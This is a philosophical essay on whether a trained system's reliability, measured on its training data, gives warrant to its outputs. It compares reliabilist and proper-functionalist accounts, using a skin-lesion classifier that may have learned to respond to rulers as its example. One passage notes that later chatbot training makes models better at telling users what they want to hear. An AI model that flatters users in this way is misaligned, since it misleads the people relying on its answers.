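# Reliability in a training environment as a basis for warrant in learned systems' beliefs

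## Warrant, luck and belief in trained systems

Epistemologists use the word *warrant* for whatever separates knowledge from merely true belief. Many of them tie warrant to reliability. Very roughly, they hold that a true belief is knowledge when it was formed in a way that mostly yields true beliefs. Image classifiers, forecasting systems and language models all learn from many examples, and their builders routinely measure their reliability and can often state how frequently their outputs are correct on further examples of the same sort. It is an open question whether reliability of this kind can give warrant to such a system's outputs. A harder question is whether any such warrant carries over to conditions that the training never covered.

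Suppose a dermatologist photographs a patient's mole and runs the picture through a classifier, a program that sorts images into "benign" and "melanoma". The program returns "melanoma", and a biopsy later confirms it. A program that returned "melanoma" for every picture would also have been right about this patient, but nobody would say that the dermatologist came to know anything by consulting it. For the dermatologist to gain knowledge from a true output, something else must also be true of the classifier, the way it reached its answer, or the clinic.

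### Warrant and three ways of being lucky

The question of what distinguishes knowledge from mere true belief goes back to Plato's *Theaetetus*. In *Warrant*, Plantinga (2000) defines warrant as the quality or quantity, possibly one that comes in degrees, "enough of which distinguishes knowledge from mere true belief". This definition leaves open what gives a belief warrant, and rival theories give different accounts. In Alvin Goldman's reliabilism, warrant depends on how often the process behind a belief yields truths. In Plantinga's own proper functionalism, it also depends on whether the believer's faculties are working as they should, in surroundings that suit them.

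Having warrant is different from having good reasons, though the two often go together. *Proper Function and the Conditions for Warrant* contrasts a camp that includes Descartes, Locke, Roderick Chisholm and Laurence BonJour, who take justification through reason to be the main or only thing a true belief needs to be knowledge, with a camp that denies this. The dispute matters greatly for trained systems. A mole classifier has no reasons in the sense these philosophers had in mind, because there is nothing it could survey and cite in its own defence. If warrant consists in reasons, the classifier's output has no warrant of its own, however good the classifier is.

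Having good reasons for a true belief is not enough to make it knowledge. *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) describes a man called Smith who is competing with Jones for a job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. Unknown to Smith, he will get the job himself, and he also has ten coins in his pocket. His conclusion is true and he has strong evidence for it, but he doesn't know it, because the coins that make it true are in his own pocket and the coins he counted were in Jones's. Philosophers call cases like this Gettier cases, and they call the difficulty of saying exactly what goes wrong in them the Gettier problem.

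Not all luck does this sort of damage. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* distinguishes evidential luck, which is luck in getting one's evidence, from veritic luck, which is luck in being right given that evidence. A hospital that is lucky to have an excellent archive of labelled photographs has evidential luck, and this doesn't count against a classifier trained on the archive. Veritic luck does the damage, and it helps to distinguish three forms of it in trained systems.

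A *lucky guess* is a true output from an unreliable process. Plantinga gives the example of a climber who has travelled two thousand miles to the mountains and, being an incurable optimist, expects sunshine tomorrow despite a forecast of wind, sleet and snow. The sun does come out, but optimism is not a reliable way to predict the weather. Similarly, a program that labels every mole a melanoma is correct when the mole is one, but it cannot distinguish melanomas from other moles.

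An *accidental hit* is a true output that a reliable process reaches by accident. Plantinga borrows the standard example from Bertrand Russell. Someone glances at a clock that stopped exactly twenty-four hours ago, reads 3:43 and is right, though glancing at a clock is normally a good way to tell the time. In the dermatologist's case, suppose the classifier is right 95 times in 100, but the clinic's software has attached another patient's photograph to the file, and both patients happen to have melanoma.

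*Accidental reliability* is harder to spot, because the process does keep getting things right, but for an accidental reason. Plantinga describes a driver passing through a district where fake barns outnumber real ones. The driver sees a real barn and thinks "barn". Morning mist happens to hide all the nearby fakes, so anyone who looked in those conditions would judge correctly. Plantinga denies that the driver knows, since the success depends on the mist. Something similar could happen at the clinic if staff habitually laid a small ruler beside any mole that worried them and the classifier came to respond to rulers. As long as the habit lasted, the classifier would be right about nearly every patient. Its accuracy would give no cause for complaint, but someone who shares Plantinga's judgment about the barn would probably want to withhold warrant. Much of the dispute over trained systems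 is about cases like this one.

### Training, testing and use

The ruler example is far-fetched for a human specialist but quite natural for a trained system because of how such systems are trained. Most current ones are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple computing units whose connections carry adjustable numbers, or weights. Millière and Buckner (2026) describe the training procedure in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. The network produces an output from an input, a loss function scores how badly the output did at the task, and an optimization algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. After millions or billions of repetitions, the network performs the task well. The mole classifier would be trained on photographs labeled with diagnoses. A language model is trained on stretches of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). To make a chatbot,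 developers then train the network further on example conversations and on answers that people have ranked.

Nobody writes a rule for recognising melanoma into the network. The loss depends only on whether the answers are right, not on how the network reaches them, so a network that responds to rulers in the photographs can get the same score as one that responds to the edges and colours of moles.

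Testing is supposed to catch some of this. Builders keep back some of their examples, the held-out cases, and check the finished network on them. A good result shows that the network has done more than memorise its training examples. It doesn't show much about whether the network relies on rulers, because builders commonly draw the held-out cases from the same source as the training examples, and if rulers appear beside melanomas in the training images, they appear beside them in the held-out images too. Millière and Buckner argue more generally, in terms from cognitive science, that performance on a task is at best defeasible evidence of competence at it, since a model can be right for the wrong reasons. The test items may have been in its training data, or it may exploit a surface regularity that happens to go along with the correct answer.

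The system's *training environment*, the range of conditions represented in the data and feedback that shaped it, may not resemble its *environment of use*, the range of conditions in which people rely on its outputs. At a second clinic, where nobody uses rulers, the reliability that the builders measured could disappear.

### What could count as the system's belief

Warrant belongs to beliefs, and it isn't obvious that a classifier or a language model has beliefs. Candidates include the system's output and some state inside the system, but the only belief involved may be the one a dermatologist forms on reading the screen.

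The simplest way to identify a model's beliefs is to take its output at face value, but its outputs can conflict. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) note in *Defining Knowledge* that a language model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin and a reworded version of the same sentence with Hamburg. In a small demonstration, they asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, about platypuses. It answered that platypuses are mammals, that mammals do not lay eggs, and that platypuses do. Whether the model knows that platypuses are mammals depends on the definition of knowledge. It does not if believing something requires consistency with one's other beliefs. It does if knowledge takes only a confident true answer and a sound justification, since the model could explain step by step which mammalian features a platypus has.

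Another version of the same idea is to look for belief in stable patterns across many outputs. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had eight configurations of fairly small language models choose between pairs of options, for instance two drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. For each configuration and theme, they fitted a simple statistical model to the choices on 400 problems and tested it on another 100. The statistical models predicted 80.4% of the held-out choices, so the choices were far from arbitrary. The language models also had to name the attribute that mattered most, but their answers matched the attribute identified by the statistical models only 61% of the time. Freedman and Toni call the statistically identified attribute a reconstruction, not the ground truth, so some of the mismatch may come from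 their method. Even so, the result makes it risky to infer a system's beliefs about its own reasons from what it writes. They settle on "superficial belief", a weak notion on which the model behaves as if it had certain priorities.

The remaining option on the system's side is an internal state. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements that such a state should meet, each of them a matter of degree:

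- *Accuracy*: it should be mostly right on settled questions where the model ought to do well.
- *Coherence*: it should roughly respect logic and survive rewording, so that a high reading for "Paris is in France" goes with a low one for the negation.
- *Uniformity*: the same method of reading the state should work whether the subject is cities, numbers or job applicants.
- *Use*: the model should actually draw on the state when it produces text. Researchers can test this by flipping the state from "true" to "false" and checking whether the answers get worse.

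None of these conditions is enough alone. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes, small separate programs that read a language model's internal activations, to tell true sentences from false ones. The probes did well on sentences without negations, but when Herrmann and Levinstein added negations, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences. The probes had apparently learned to detect something that coincided with truth in the original data, so the tool for finding beliefs was itself only accidentally reliable. Coherence alone is not enough either, because "most Westerners believe this" forms a pattern about as coherent as "this is true". There is also weak evidence against uniformity, since the internal direction that marks truth seems to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann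 and Levinstein leave open whether any language model has a state that meets all four conditions.

They considered requiring reasonable beliefs but chose true ones, partly because truth is easier to test and partly because true beliefs do more to explain success. This accuracy requirement has an odd consequence for warrant, because a system counts as a believer only if it is already mostly right about some class of questions. Its reliability on that class is a condition of attributing beliefs to it, so that reliability can't be a further discovery in its favour. Its reliability on everything else still has to be shown, including on the contested or novel questions for which people would most like a trustworthy answer.

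Some people argue that looking for knowledge in a language model is misguided because the model only predicts sequences of words. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what training rewarded with how the system achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, and humans still track the truth in some domains. Millière and Buckner call the mistake the "redescription fallacy". Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul have proposed that language models have "instrumental knowledge" and perhaps some of the worldly knowledge that people have. In response, Goddu, Noë and Thompson doubt that mere prediction could yield causal understanding. They also object to treating a model as an agent at all: a map does not know the way home, and an abacus isn't clever at arithmetic. The comparison with evolution has some force against their doubt about prediction but much less against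 their objection about agents, since a state could track the truth very well inside something that is no more a knower than an abacus is.

Expert opinion was split in 2024, when Fierro and colleagues asked 105 respondents, about half of them philosophers and 36% computer scientists, which definitions of knowledge they accepted and whether language models know anything. Among the philosophers, 54% said that the models of the day did not know anything and 11% said that they did. When asked whether such models could know anything in theory, 33% of the philosophers said no and 24% said yes. Computer scientists were more likely to say yes, with 34% doing so for current models and 55% in theory. The sample was small and the models have changed a great deal since, so the figures are best read as a record of opinion at the time.

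### If only the user has beliefs

The sceptics' view does not end the inquiry, because people form beliefs by using abacuses and maps, and some of those beliefs are knowledge. Whether such a belief is knowledge depends partly on where the person uses the instrument. A thermometer built for living rooms can give its owner knowledge of the temperature there. If the same thermometer happens to give a correct reading in an oven, the cook who trusts it is lucky. The cook's mistake is to use the thermometer outside the conditions in which it works.

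Most of the questions about warrant remain if we treat the mole classifier as an instrument, like the thermometer. Whether the dermatologist's belief is warranted depends on how often the classifier's outputs are true, and in which clinics. A mixed-up photograph undermines that warrant, and so, arguably, does a classifier that responds to rulers. It also still matters what training selected for. Herrmann and Levinstein remark that the later stages of chatbot training make models better at telling users what they want to hear. A model that does this is a poor instrument for finding things out, whether or not it believes anything. The four requirements for belief no longer serve their original purpose, but they are still of some use as checks on how the instrument works.

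The user becomes part of the process that forms the belief. A dermatologist who consults the classifier only on sharp, well-lit photographs forms beliefs differently, and probably more reliably, than a colleague who runs every photograph through it. The user can also learn things that the classifier can't take into account, such as that the clinic has just replaced its camera. Epistemologists call such information a defeater when it removes or weakens the warrant a belief would otherwise have.

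Trained systems also raise a new question about what a user must know to have a warranted belief. Suppose two dermatologists use the same classifier on the same patients and reach the same correct diagnoses. One has studied the test results and checked that the clinic's patients resemble those in the test, while the other believes whatever appears on a screen. If warrant requires only reliability, and the classifier is reliable at this clinic, it is hard to say what the second dermatologist lacks.

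## Choosing a standard of warrant: reliable processes

On the best-known reliability theory, the dermatologist who simply believes the screen may be fully justified, provided the classifier is good enough. Goldman (1979) argued in *What Is Justified Belief?* that people can be justified in a belief without knowing that they are and without being able to give an argument for it. For example, someone who learned a fact from excellent evidence but has forgotten the evidence is still justified in believing the fact. On his view, justification depends on the process that caused the belief. Perception, memory and good reasoning yield justified beliefs because they are mostly right, whereas wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation yield unjustified ones because they often go wrong.

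A process in Goldman's sense is a general procedure for turning inputs into beliefs, not a single event in someone's head, because only something general can be right 80% of the time. Its reliability is a ratio:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{true beliefs the process produces}}{\text{all beliefs the process produces}}$$

Goldman sets no exact threshold, because he thinks the ordinary idea of justification is too vague to have one. The threshold is below 100%, though, so a justified belief can be false. He also leaves open whether to count only the beliefs a process actually produces in the long run or also those it would produce in other realistic circumstances, since people normally expect the two figures to be about the same. For a classifier that responds to rulers they could be far apart, since the staff might easily stop using them. (There is also the generality problem: one belief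 belongs to many process types, each with its own ratio.)

Reasoning needs slightly different treatment, since even excellent reasoning can lead from false premises to false conclusions. Goldman calls a process *conditionally reliable* if enough of its outputs are true when its inputs are true. The theory then has two rules:

- If a belief comes directly from a reliable process that takes no other beliefs as inputs, such as vision, it is justified.
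- If a belief comes directly from a conditionally reliable process that does take other beliefs as inputs, such as inference, it is justified as long as those other beliefs are.

No other beliefs are justified. Suppose the dermatologist sees "melanoma" on the screen and infers that the patient has melanoma. The rule for vision applies to the belief about the screen, and the rule for inference applies to the diagnosis. The inference's conditional reliability is the share of the classifier's "melanoma" outputs that are correct. If that share is high enough, the diagnosis is justified, even if the dermatologist has never looked at a test result.

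Goldman adds a requirement to deal with people who ignore evidence. The believer must have had no other reliable process available that would have led them to give up the belief. In his example, Jones's parents falsely tell him that he had amnesia when he was seven and that his memories of that time are inventions. Jones has every reason to trust them, but he goes on believing the memories, which are in fact genuine. Goldman denies that Jones is justified. A dermatologist who has read a trustworthy report that the clinic's new camera confuses the classifier, but ignores it, would also fail this requirement, even if the report was mistaken.

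So far this is a theory of justification, which is not the same as warrant. Graham (2019) points out in *Why Should Warrant Persist in Demon Worlds?* that a false belief cannot have warrant in Plantinga's sense, though other epistemologists use the word more loosely for something close to justification. Goldman holds that knowledge requires justification, but that a justified true belief can still fall short of knowledge, as in Gettier's cases. A reliabilist account of warrant therefore needs both a reliable process and a way to deal with the luck in such cases. It also has to settle which cases count in the ratio.

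### Reliable where?

Goldman saw a difficulty with judging a process by its reliability in the world the believer lives in. In a world where a benevolent demon makes wishes come true, wishful thinking is reliable, but many people would not want to call the resulting beliefs justified. One of his suggestions was to count only environments that nobody has arranged to fit or frustrate people's beliefs. Graham, in *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40*, objects that people rearrange their surroundings all the time, and that turning on the lights at night doesn't make their beliefs about what they see unjustified. The restriction would be especially awkward for trained systems, because a clinic may well standardise its lighting and camera positions so that the software will work.

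The malicious demon problem causes more trouble for reliabilism. Stewart Cohen devised it and first published it with Keith Lehrer in 1983. In Graham's version, Norma walks around a park and forms mostly true beliefs about what she sees. Vicki is her exact psychological duplicate, but she is floating in a vat while a computer feeds her the same experiences, so her beliefs about her surroundings are nearly all false. Many philosophers still think Vicki is just as justified as Norma, because she is responding to her experience as she should. If they are right, a belief can be justified without being reliably formed in the believer's own world.

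Some reliabilists insist that Vicki is not justified, a reply that Ernest Sosa called "heroic". They usually grant her some other status, as Jack Lyons does when he says she is rational. Timothy Williamson, who is not a reliabilist, also denies that she is justified, because he holds that only beliefs that amount to knowledge are. He regards her as blameless, like a driver who speeds because of a faulty speedometer. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, doubts that this is enough. Vicki does seem to be believing as she should, since if someone in her position seems to be sipping coffee, it would be odd for her to believe that she isn't, or to suspend judgment.

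Other reliabilists agree that Vicki is justified and look for a different set of worlds in which to measure reliability. Goldman's 1979 paper suggests one option, that a belief in any world is justified if the process behind it is reliable in *our* world. Perception is reliable here, so Vicki is justified, while wishful thinking does not justify beliefs even in a world where a demon makes it reliable. In 1986 Goldman instead proposed using "normal worlds", which fit our general beliefs about the actual world. He abandoned this two years later because it was unclear whose beliefs counted, or which ones, and because of a counterexample he credited to Cohen. Imagine aliens whose world is full of clairvoyance waves, which they use to detect things as accurately as we do by light and sound. Their beliefs seem justified, but clairvoyance is not reliable in our world or in worlds that fit our general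 beliefs about it. Graham notes that the aliens are a problem for both proposals.

Sosa responded by distinguishing two kinds of justification. A belief is *apt-justified* if it comes from an intellectual ability that is reliable in the believer's world, and *adroit-justified* if it comes from one that is reliable in ours. Vicki's beliefs are only adroit-justified and the aliens' are only apt-justified. Juan Comesaña has a similar view, which draws on two-dimensional semantics, a way of giving one sentence two sets of truth conditions. The sentence "Vicki's way of forming beliefs is actually reliable" is true if we hold our own world fixed as the actual one, and false if we treat Vicki's world as the actual one.

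Graham has two complaints about Sosa's version. First, "our actual world" refers to the speaker's own world, just as "here" refers to the speaker's location. If Vicki called her own perceptual beliefs adroit-justified, she would therefore be wrong, although Graham thinks she would be right to call them justified. Second, if one of the aliens were in a vat and deceived by a computer, its beliefs would be neither apt-justified nor adroit-justified, though the alien seems to be in just as good a position as Vicki.

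Proposals of this sort credit Vicki because her faculties work well somewhere else, and Graham asks why that should help her where she is. He has Scottish banknotes in his wallet that would buy coffee in Glasgow. Cafés in New Jersey won't take them, and what they would buy in Glasgow doesn't make them worth anything there. (Graham thinks the question does have an answer, based on the functions of perceptual systems.)

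Moving a trained system puts it in a mild version of Vicki's predicament. If the mole classifier goes to a clinic where nobody uses rulers, it loses its warrant under a standard based on its present environment but might keep some under one based on its home environment. The intuition about Vicki only weakly supports letting it keep any, because that intuition depends on how things seem to her and on her responding properly. An unsuspecting dermatologist at the new clinic may have a similar excuse, but it is doubtful that the classifier does. Vicki's false beliefs could not be knowledge anyway. But suppose a real tree happened to be standing beside the vat just as the computer showed her one. She would be right that a tree was nearby, but hardly anyone would say she knew it. Whatever Vicki keeps in the vat is less than warrant, and a true output from the relocated classifier could fall short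 in the same way.

### Lucky guesses, mix-ups and fake barns

Reliabilism explains why most lucky guesses are unjustified. Optimism about the weather produces a poor ratio of true to false beliefs, so the climber who gets a sunny day was not justified in expecting one. The program that calls every mole a melanoma usually has a poor ratio too, but its ratio depends on which patients it sees. On a ward that admits only patients with confirmed melanomas, it would be right every time. A process can therefore have a high ratio entirely because of its environment, even if it cannot tell one case from another.

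Many epistemologists add a condition on knowledge that concerns the particular belief as well as the process, and Beddor describes two. Robert Nozick's *sensitivity* requires that if the belief had been false, the person would not have formed it by the same method. *Safety* requires that the belief is true in the most similar situations in which the person forms it by the same method, which roughly means that it could not easily have been false. The program that always answers "melanoma" is not sensitive, because it would have given the same answer about a healthy patient. On the melanoma ward its answers may still be safe, if no healthy patient could easily have ended up there.

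The safety condition works better for beliefs that are true by accident. In the case of the mixed-up photographs, the classifier is reliable, and its diagnosis is true and probably justified by Goldman's rules. But the diagnosis could easily have been false, because this patient might have had a harmless mole while the stranger in the photograph had a melanoma. It is therefore unsafe and does not count as knowledge.

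Fake barns raise a similar problem on a larger scale. The original example, which Goldman published in 1976 and credits to Carl Ginet, has no mist to hide the fakes. Many philosophers deny that the man who sees the one real barn knows that it is a barn, because he could easily have been looking at a fake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes *global reliability*, how well a type of process does across all or many of its uses, from *local reliability*, how well it does in scenarios closely linked to the one in question. The man's way of recognising barns is globally reliable but locally unreliable. On Goldman's 1986 account, knowledge requires both.

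The safety condition must be worded carefully to reach the same result. The man believes that one particular building is a barn, and since it really is a barn, it could not easily have been a fake. His belief is unsafe only if we also count the false beliefs he could easily have formed in the same way about the buildings around it. Counting those beliefs makes safety close to a requirement of local reliability.

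### Reliability by accident

Some processes are reliable both globally and locally, but seemingly by accident. In Laurence BonJour's example, Norman is a clairvoyant who has no evidence for or against his having the power. One day he comes to believe, on a hunch, that the US president is in New York. He is right, as he always is about such things. BonJour, as Beddor explains, denies that the belief is justified. If Norman thinks he is clairvoyant, he thinks so without reason. If he doesn't, then as far as he can tell he has no way of knowing where the president is, and he should dismiss the idea as a hunch.

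Keith Lehrer's Truetemp is in a similar position. A surgeon secretly implants a device in his head that measures the temperature and gives him accurate thoughts about it. He finds himself thinking that it is exactly 74.5 degrees outside, never checks, and is right. Lehrer denies that Truetemp knows the temperature, even though the device produces a high ratio of true beliefs to false ones and those beliefs are safe.

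Judging reliability by how a process performs in our world helps with Norman, because clairvoyance is unreliable here, but it doesn't help much with Truetemp. As Beddor explains, nobody in our world has a device like Truetemp's, and in the most similar worlds where somebody does, it works.

Goldman's proviso about ignored evidence looks more promising. Norman presumably knows that people do not usually learn where presidents are from hunches, and Truetemp presumably knows that people cannot usually tell the temperature to half a degree. Using this knowledge would have made them doubt their beliefs. On this reading, both men have a reliable process but ignore a defeater, so neither is a counterexample to the amended theory. *Knowledge and Reliability* also defends Goldman, arguing that the best-known cases against him are ambiguous and fail on either reading. The weakness of the appeal to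 defeaters is that the verdict depends on what Norman happens to know about other people. If he knew nothing about them, the amended theory would still count his belief as justified.

Lyons looks instead at where the ability came from. He holds that a belief that does not rest on inference is justified only if it comes from a "primal system", roughly a mental module that arose through some combination of learning and innate constraints. Truetemp's device is neither learned nor innate, so his beliefs do not qualify. Nyrmoon belongs to an extraterrestrial species that evolved clairvoyance, and Lyons thinks he is justified even though he has never considered how reliable his clairvoyance is. Beddor responds with Nyrmoon's cousin Noramoon, who was born without the ability but an hour later acquired an even better one from radioactive waste. Her case makes it less clear that origins matter so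 much. Lyons's requirement would also be hard to apply to trained systems. The mole classifier comes closer to meeting it than Truetemp's device does, because it learned its ability, but it would have learned to respond to rulers through the same training.

The dermatologist who just believes the screen is at least better off than Truetemp, who has no reason to trust his thoughts about the temperature. A clinic's decision to install a diagnostic program is some reason to trust it.

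Henderson and Horgan (2006), in *Transglobal Reliabilism*, propose a more demanding kind of reliability, *transglobal reliability*, which is reliability across a wide range of the possible environments compatible with having experiences like ours. They compare two people in fake-barn country. Athena recognises barns in the ordinary way, which works well almost everywhere else but not here. Fortuna takes yellow buildings for barns, a rule that works in this district but would fail in most places. Fortuna is the more reliable of the two in this district, but Henderson and Horgan side with Athena because they regard merely locally reliable processes as too risky. They can't settle for reliability across the believer's own world either, if they want to say that Vicki is justified.

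"A wide range" is hard to define. It cannot mean most possible environments, because there are infinitely many and no way to measure what share of them a given group makes up, as Henderson and Horgan accept. Graham has replied that transglobal reliability is good to have but that justification does not require it. His counterexample is perception, which justifies beliefs and is non-accidentally reliable, but is not always transglobally reliable. Vision, for instance, would be a poor guide in a world full of mirages. Graham suspects that Henderson and Horgan have confused merely local reliability with accidental reliability. Even Fortuna's rule differs from a run of heads from a fair coin, because it would keep working in similar situations nearby. Graham himself requires non-accidental reliability in normal conditions.

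A classifier that responds to rulers is a lot like Fortuna. One that has learned what melanomas look like, but is used in a clinic full of harmless moles that closely resemble them, is like Athena. A patient who only wanted a correct diagnosis today would be better off with the ruler classifier, as long as the staff were still using rulers. Almost every trained system would probably fail Henderson and Horgan's test, since training data cover a narrow range of the conditions that could arise. A system that is good at one job in one kind of place could meet Graham's requirement, but that requirement needs an account of which conditions are normal and what makes reliability non-accidental.

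### Do other people share these judgments?

Much of the case against simple reliabilism rests on verdicts that many philosophers find obvious. *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions* (Weinberg, Nichols and Stich, 2001) argued that if certain hypotheses about such intuitions were true, a good deal of epistemology would be in serious trouble, and that there was already substantial evidence for some of those hypotheses. Researchers have since asked members of the public about both the fake-barn and Truetemp cases.

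For *Epistemic Intuitions in Fake-Barn Thought Experiments*, Colaço, Buckwalter and colleagues recruited 234 people in public places in New Jersey and New York and analysed the answers of the 169 who passed a comprehension check. Participants read about Gerald, who is driving through an area where a tornado has destroyed most of the houses and the townspeople have put up convincing façades. He points out a cow and a real house to his son. Participants rated whether he knew what he had seen, from 0 ("doesn't know") to 6 ("knows"). When Gerald had not yet passed any façades, the average was 5.05 for the cow and 4.11 for the house. When he had passed many, it was 5.19 and 4.51. The fakes lowered the ratings for the house somewhat, but the averages stayed on the "knows" side of the scale, and the number of façades he had passed made no detectable difference. Participants over 30 gave the house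 3.64 on average, compared with 4.89 among younger ones.

Bergenholtz, Busch and Praëm (2021), in *Further Insights on Fake-Barn Cases and Intuition Variation*, did not replicate the age difference. They gave the house story to 428 people online and analysed responses from 395, of whom 65.8% said that Gerald knew he had seen a house. Adding a picture of the scene helped people understand the story but did not change their verdicts, so confusion does not explain those verdicts well. Even epistemologists have tended to attribute knowledge when given cases of this kind.

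The results for Truetemp are messier. In 2008 Swain and colleagues reported that people were less willing to say Truetemp knew the temperature if they had just read about a clear case of knowledge, and more willing after a clear case of ignorance. *The Stability of Philosophical Intuitions* (2019) reports failed attempts to replicate this, and larger experiments have mostly failed too. In one of them, 1,626 people read about Charles, who always gets the temperature right because a falling rock "rewired" his brain. They rated their agreement that he knew the temperature on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.61 for the story alone, 3.47 after a clear case of knowledge and 3.53 after a clear case of ignorance. Another 555 people read a story very close to Lehrer's own and answered yes or no. Of those who read it alone, 61% said yes, and the order of the stories again made no significant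 difference. But when 740 people gave yes-or-no answers about the falling rock, only 39% of those who read it alone said yes, compared with 57% of those who first read about a clear case of ignorance. The wording of the story and the form of the question may matter more than the order.

On the whole, the instability that worried Weinberg and colleagues has not turned up. Knobe (2020), in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable*, reports that people's intuitions tend to stay the same even when researchers change the situation in ways one might expect to shift them. This does not help critics of reliabilism much, because the stable judgment often goes against them. If about two thirds of people think that Gerald knows he has seen a house, critics cannot safely start an argument from the premise that he obviously doesn't.

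A majority can be wrong. Bergenholtz and colleagues found that people were more likely to attribute knowledge to Gerald if they held a subjectivist view of knowledge, roughly that whether someone knows something depends on how things look to that person. Some may have meant only that Gerald was sure, reasonable and right. The surveys also tested judgments about knowledge, whereas BonJour's complaint about Norman concerns justification. Still, anyone who denies warrant to the classifier that responds to rulers needs to explain why its resemblance to fake barns or to Truetemp's device counts against it. The reason might be that the classifier's outputs could easily have been wrong, or that its success comes from the wrong source.

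## Choosing a standard of warrant: proper function

According to Plantinga's proper functionalism, a belief lacks warrant if the faculties that produced it weren't working as they should, even if those faculties have a good record of producing true beliefs.

The notion of working properly comes from biology and medicine. A resting human heart should beat about 55 to 80 times a minute, so one that beats only 10 times is malfunctioning. Plantinga calls the specification of how a thing should work its *design plan*. *Warrant* treats the plan as a set of triples of circumstance, response and purpose. For example, when the body overheats, it sweats in order to cool down. The plan doesn't cover every circumstance, and it specifies no response to a steamroller. It also leaves out by-products. Plantinga imagines building a refrigerator that squawks whenever a screwdriver touches a certain wire. The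 squawk results from how he built the refrigerator but isn't part of its purpose.

Working properly is also different from working in the usual way. If a nuclear disaster blinded nearly everyone, the few people who could still see would not have defective eyes.

### Plantinga's four conditions

The faculties that produce a belief must be working properly. This rules out the case of the ageing forest ranger, which Roderick Chisholm attributed to Alexius Meinong. The ranger has wind chimes outside his kitchen window, and when he hears them he believes that the wind is blowing. He hasn't noticed that he is going deaf and can no longer hear the chimes. He sometimes hallucinates their sound, and on some of those occasions the wind is blowing. His belief is then true, and he has as much reason for it as he ever had, but he doesn't know that the wind is blowing. Nothing is wrong with his surroundings,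 as Boyce and Plantinga point out in *Proper Functionalism*, so the fault is in his own faculties.

A reliabilist can agree about the ranger, because hallucinated chimes are no guide to the wind. Plantinga therefore offers another case, the *epistemically serendipitous brain lesion*. Sam has a rare brain lesion that makes him believe many things, most of them wildly false, but also that he has a brain lesion. He has no evidence for this belief, and he attributes his odd opinions to an original mind. Since the lesion causes this belief in everyone who has it, the process always produces a true belief. Even so, Sam doesn't know that he has a lesion. Plantinga says this is because the belief comes from damage and is not part of the design plan.

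Richard Feldman suspected that reliability alone explained warrant in Plantinga's theory. Plantinga (1993), in *Why We Need Proper Function*, replied with cases in which a reliable faculty goes wrong. In one, his vision is reliable, but after too much vodka he sees pink rats crawling over his bed, and his belief in the rats has no warrant. But a reliabilist can answer that the process was drunken vision, which is unreliable. The lesion case is harder to answer this way, because the more narrowly we describe the process behind Sam's belief, the more reliable it seems. Tolly (2021), in *Swampman*, argues that a more robust reliability condition can handle Plantinga's cases. One such condition requires reliability across a broader class of processes as well as a narrow one. Sam's belief would fail this condition, since most of what the lesion makes him believe is false.

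Plantinga's requirement allows for some malfunction. People who need glasses can still know what they see, and a person who can't hear high notes can learn a lot by ear. A man whose memory adds ten years to every date he reads can know the dates if he has learned to subtract ten.

A belief can have little warrant even when the faculties that produced it are working properly, because they may be in the wrong environment. In Plantinga's example, you pass your annual cognitive check-up at MIT and then, without knowing it, wake up on a planet near Alpha Centauri. Elephants there are invisible to humans but give off radiation that makes humans believe a trumpet is sounding nearby. When an elephant passes, you form that belief. Your faculties are working properly, but the belief has little warrant, and it would have little even if a trumpet really were sounding nearby in a soundproof booth. *Warrant*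 compares this to a car in perfect working order that won't run under water. Plantinga therefore adds that the environment must be sufficiently like the one the faculties were designed for. Creatures native to the planet might have different faculties and know about the elephants, and a human visitor who knew exactly how the place was misleading could allow for it.

The relevant part of the design plan must also aim at truth. Someone with a dangerous illness may be more hopeful than the statistics allow, and the hope may improve their chances. If that is its purpose, the hope is working properly, but the patient doesn't know that they will recover, even if they do. Boyce and Moon, in *An Explanationist Defense of Proper Functionalism*, give the example of a parent at a daughter's basketball game who is sure that she was fouled, though nobody saw it clearly and everyone else suspends judgment.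 She was fouled, and the parent's bias is working as such biases do, but the parent doesn't know that she was fouled. Plantinga also considers the reverse case, in which an illness happens to remove a patient's optimism, so that they believe what the statistics support. Something has malfunctioned, but the belief still has warrant because the parts of the design plan that aim at truth are working properly.

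A design that aims at truth is not enough for warrant, because the design may be bad. Plantinga imagines a well-meaning but incompetent angel who sets out to create thinkers with true beliefs, but designs them so badly that most of their beliefs are absurdly false. These creatures work exactly as designed, in the environment the angel intended for them, and the design aims at truth. But when one of them is right, it is only by luck. So warrant also requires a high objective probability that a belief is true, given that faculties of this kind produced it while working properly in an environment of this kind. Plantinga regards this as the important truth in reliabilism. Like Goldman, he doesn't say how high the probability must be.

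His first approximation is that a belief has warrant if and only if it meets all four conditions, and that the more firmly a person holds such a belief, the more warrant it has. He includes firmness because a dim memory of owning a red bicycle forty years ago can meet the conditions as well as the belief that 7 + 5 = 12 does, but has much less warrant.

### Mini-environments

Some Gettier cases turned out to meet these conditions. In one, Plantinga drives his Chevrolet van to a football game at Notre Dame and parks in the coach's space. The coach's staff tow the van away and destroy it. Plantinga has just won another Chevrolet van in a contest, but he hasn't heard the news. When someone asks what he drives, he says that he owns a Chevrolet van. His belief is true, but it isn't knowledge. If the staff had left the van alone, the same faculties would have worked in the same way in apparently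 the same environment, and he would have known. Both situations meet the four conditions, so the conditions can't be sufficient for knowledge.

*Warrant* had already attributed such cases to small mismatches between a person's faculties and the local surroundings. People naturally tend to believe what others tell them, for instance, but this works only when the others know the truth and are willing to share it. Plantinga concluded that, at least in the central cases, testimony gives the hearer warrant only if the speaker believes what they say and has warrant for it. If the classifier's output counts as testimony and the classifier has no beliefs, the dermatologist can't get warrant from it in this way. Treating the classifier as an instrument, like a thermometer, avoids this problem.

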